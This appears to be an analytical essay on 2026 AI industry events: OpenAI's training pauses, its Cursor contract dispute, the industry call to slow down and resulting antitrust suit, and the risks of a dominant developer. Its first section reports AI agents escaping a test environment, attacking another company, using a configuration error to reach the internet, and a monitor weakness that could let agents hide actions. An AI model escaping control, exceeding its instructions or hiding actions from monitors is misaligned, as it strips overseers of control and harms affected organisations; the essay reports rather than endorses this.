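### Two pauses and a shelved model

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. On 18 August, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that OpenAI had since paused some of the training of its newest models for two weeks and moved resources to safety work.

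A second pause began around 20 September, after a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that during the pause, OpenAI set teams of AI agents to break out of its restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws in software that OpenAI used, moved from one system to another and reached the internet. OpenAI repaired the weaknesses and resumed training on 1 October.

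OpenAI decided for itself when it was safe to resume training frontier AI. Two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, had reviewed its internal systems earlier in the year. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), they found a weakness that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from the company's monitors. OpenAI told the groups it had fixed all the flaws that affected its main safeguards, but they had not verified this.

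The two pauses lasted 25 days in total. They did not stop all progress, but if they had, OpenAI would have gained about one point less on Epoch AI's capability index, at the current rate of progress. That is a small difference in the long run, but slightly more than the margin by which Claude Fable 5 had taken first place in June. The pauses therefore put OpenAI's ranking at risk, but not its place among the leading companies.

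OpenAI probably gave up more by shelving GPT-6.1 Astra. It had planned to release the model in October, so customers waited up to seven weeks longer for an improvement. The older GPT-6 Astra was then just behind Anthropic's best model, and a new release might have put OpenAI ahead. The delay gave Anthropic and Google some time, and it protected anyone whose systems the shelved model might have entered without permission.

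OpenAI also had selfish reasons to be cautious. By then it had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, and a public release could have greatly increased that number. A model that exceeds its instructions is also a problem for its owner. Even a developer that meant to seize power would stop to repair a disobedient model, because it would want obedient systems at least as much as an honest developer would. So the pauses are evidence that OpenAI takes some risks seriously, but they are little evidence of how it would use a model that followed its instructions exactly.

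### Cutting off a competitor's product

Cursor is a popular program for writing code with AI models from several companies. In August 2026, SpaceX, which had absorbed Elon Musk's AI company xAI, bought Cursor for $60 billion. Fortune (2026) reported when the companies agreed to the deal that SpaceX wanted a product to compete with Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. OpenAI had supplied Cursor with models for nearly four years. Two weeks after the purchase, OpenAI gave notice that it would stop on 12 November and would not provide any new models before then.

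OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) justifies cancelling its contract with Cursor by citing the record of Musk's companies. Twitter had broken its contract with OpenAI after Musk bought it, and Musk had admitted under oath that xAI had violated OpenAI's terms of service. OpenAI could cancel only within a limited time after Cursor changed hands, and it gave the longest notice the contract allowed. OpenAI also argued that having a model as capable as Astra made it more accountable for its customers' actions.

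These are plausible reasons, but OpenAI also stood to gain. *OpenAI’s Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026), by the market research firm IDC, pointed out that the decision turned access to models into a competitive weapon and strengthened Codex. Musk and Altman had also just fought a bitter lawsuit, which Musk lost in May.

OpenAI never carried out its threat to cut off Cursor. *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX's Grok Build* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI extended access when the deadline arrived and announced a new agreement on 2 December. By then SpaceX had renamed Cursor Grok Build. OpenAI will keep supplying it with models, including Astra, in return for stronger protections on how others use the models and their outputs. Neither company has published the financial terms.

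OpenAI attributed its change of mind to technical progress by the two companies' teams, but gave no details. Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face* relays unconfirmed guesses by the news site TechCrunch. OpenAI may have wanted the revenue before its stock-market listing, and SpaceX may have hoped to rent data centres to OpenAI. The threat may also have won OpenAI the better terms.

A refusal like this can be unprofitable while there are other suppliers. Suppose developers spend 100 a year on OpenAI's models through Cursor, and OpenAI earns 1.5 times as much from any of that spending that moves to Codex. If OpenAI cuts Cursor off and a third of the spending moves to Codex, it earns 50 instead of 100, because the other developers stay with Cursor and use Claude or Gemini. The refusal is profitable only if more than two-thirds of the spending moves. If no other company had a comparable model, nearly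 all of it might move, and OpenAI could earn almost 150.

In 2025, Anthropic cut off Windsurf's access to Claude after reports that OpenAI might buy the start-up, whose coding tool ran on Claude by default. *AI Neutrality* (2026), a policy paper from Vanderbilt University, examines the case. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, said at the time that it would be odd to sell Claude to OpenAI. The purchase fell through, and Windsurf regained access after a company that did not build competing models bought it. Anthropic therefore seems to have objected to the buyer rather than to anything Windsurf had done.

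Neither refusal would count as an abuse in most industries, where companies may usually choose their customers. A refusal is more serious when the customer's business cannot survive without the supplier. *AI Neutrality* argues that AI companies gain power over other firms as their models become essential to commerce, and that the law should require them to treat those firms alike.

Such a rule would be hard to apply to Project Glasswing, in which Anthropic gave some organisations a model that it denied to others. The rule would need an exception for dangerous abilities, and somebody would have to decide which abilities qualified. If the developer decided, it could refuse to supply a competitor and call the refusal a safety measure. OpenAI's notice to Cursor cited both competition and safety.

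### The call to slow down

On 12 September 2026, Amodei called on the industry to pace its progress, and Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day. Altman wrote that OpenAI had been discussing the subject for weeks, although on 23 August he had warned against giving up too much liberty for safety.

The safety argument was that AI agents were escaping control and breaking into companies' systems, and that developers needed time to catch up. In July, senior staff at several leading companies had signed a statement acknowledging intense pressure against slowing down alone.

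Smaller companies suspected another motive. David Bellamy of the Institute of Foundation Models, which is backed by the United Arab Emirates, estimates that the institute's model is about six months behind those of OpenAI and Anthropic. In WKAR's *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger*, he says that an industry-wide freeze would give the market to whichever company has the strongest model when it starts. Nick Frosst, a co-founder of the Canadian developer Cohere, made a similar point about companies that already have the most computing power, money and customers.

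Whether they are right depends on who slows down. Take a follower that is six months behind, at the normal pace of progress:

| What happens | Follower reaches the leaders' present level | Follower catches up with the leaders |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody slows down | After 6 months | Never |
| Only the leaders go at half speed | After 6 months | After 12 months |
| Everyone goes at half speed | After 12 months | Never |
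| Everyone stops | Never | Never |

Bellamy's institute would gain from a slowdown by the leaders alone but lose from one that covered everybody. Anthropic's prospectus, as Mowshowitz reads it, commits the company to slow down only if the whole industry does. That supports the smaller firms' charge about the effect of a slowdown, but does not prove that its purpose is to protect the leaders. Microsoft's chief executive also supports slowing down, although his company's models do not lead the field. The smaller firms have an interest too, since they want to sell better models soon, and none of their arguments shows that the danger is imaginary.

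President Trump objected that only China would be happy about an American slowdown. Susan Rice, a former national security adviser, proposed negotiating a freeze with China instead. Amodei accepted that any such agreement would need watertight verification unless it was so limited that cheating could not threaten a country's military survival.

Four people who pay for AI subscriptions filed a lawsuit in federal court in California on 18 September, accusing Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (Musk's AI business) of an illegal agreement that will make their subscriptions less valuable. They want to represent other subscribers across the country. They object to replacing each company's own responsibility with "collective restraint". They don't object to a company slowing down on its own, as Huamani (2026) explains in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement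 on AI*, or to the companies asking Congress for an exemption from antitrust law.

Amodei had foreseen the problem and asked the government for a narrow waiver that would let companies discuss safety. Altman replied that OpenAI did not think it had to wait for one before starting work. To win, the plaintiffs will probably need to show that the companies did more than endorse the same idea in public on the same day.

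SpaceXAI tried to leave the case and take its part of the dispute to private arbitration. The judge refused to let it separate itself from the other companies, according to *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action* (Mathur-Ashton, 16 November 2026). The ruling was procedural and did not settle whether the companies had made an illegal agreement.

There is also little sign of a slowdown. By the end of November, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had each released a stronger model. The companies may have gained some goodwill from the call, but subscribers have lost little so far. The public has not received the protection that supporters expected, nor have the leading companies received the protection that critics expected.

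### A company without rivals

Competition discouraged these companies from mistreating customers, but it also discouraged caution. OpenAI risked losing business by threatening Cursor, because developers could turn to other models. Companies also risked losing business by being cautious, as the staff who signed the July statement complained. A dominant developer would escape both pressures. It could spend a year testing a dangerous model, or cut off a customer it disliked, without losing business to a rival.

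A developer might therefore become more careful about accidents as it became dominant, but less considerate towards the people who depended on it. Most recent examples of restraint concern accidents and misuse, so they provide little evidence about how a dominant developer would treat those people. The Windsurf and Cursor cases, which are the closest evidence on that question, are less reassuring.

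Restricting access to a model would also have longer-lasting effects if its developer were dominant. When Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview, it expected competitors to offer something similar within a year, so an organisation it left out could expect to wait a few months for an alternative. A dominant developer that restricted its best model for equally good reasons might decide for decades which hospitals and governments could defend themselves.

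The public record has gaps too. Much of it comes from the companies' own announcements, and a company is more likely to announce a model it has held back than one it has secretly used for its own benefit. Even an accurate record of good behaviour would prove little about a developer that planned to restrain itself only until it became dominant.

A company would show restraint more clearly if it supplied a competitor that it could safely have refused, or let outsiders choose who received its best model. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to Google, a direct competitor, but Google also owns part of Anthropic and sells access to the model through its cloud service, so Anthropic had good reasons not to refuse. A developer that needed no investors or cloud company would not have those reasons.
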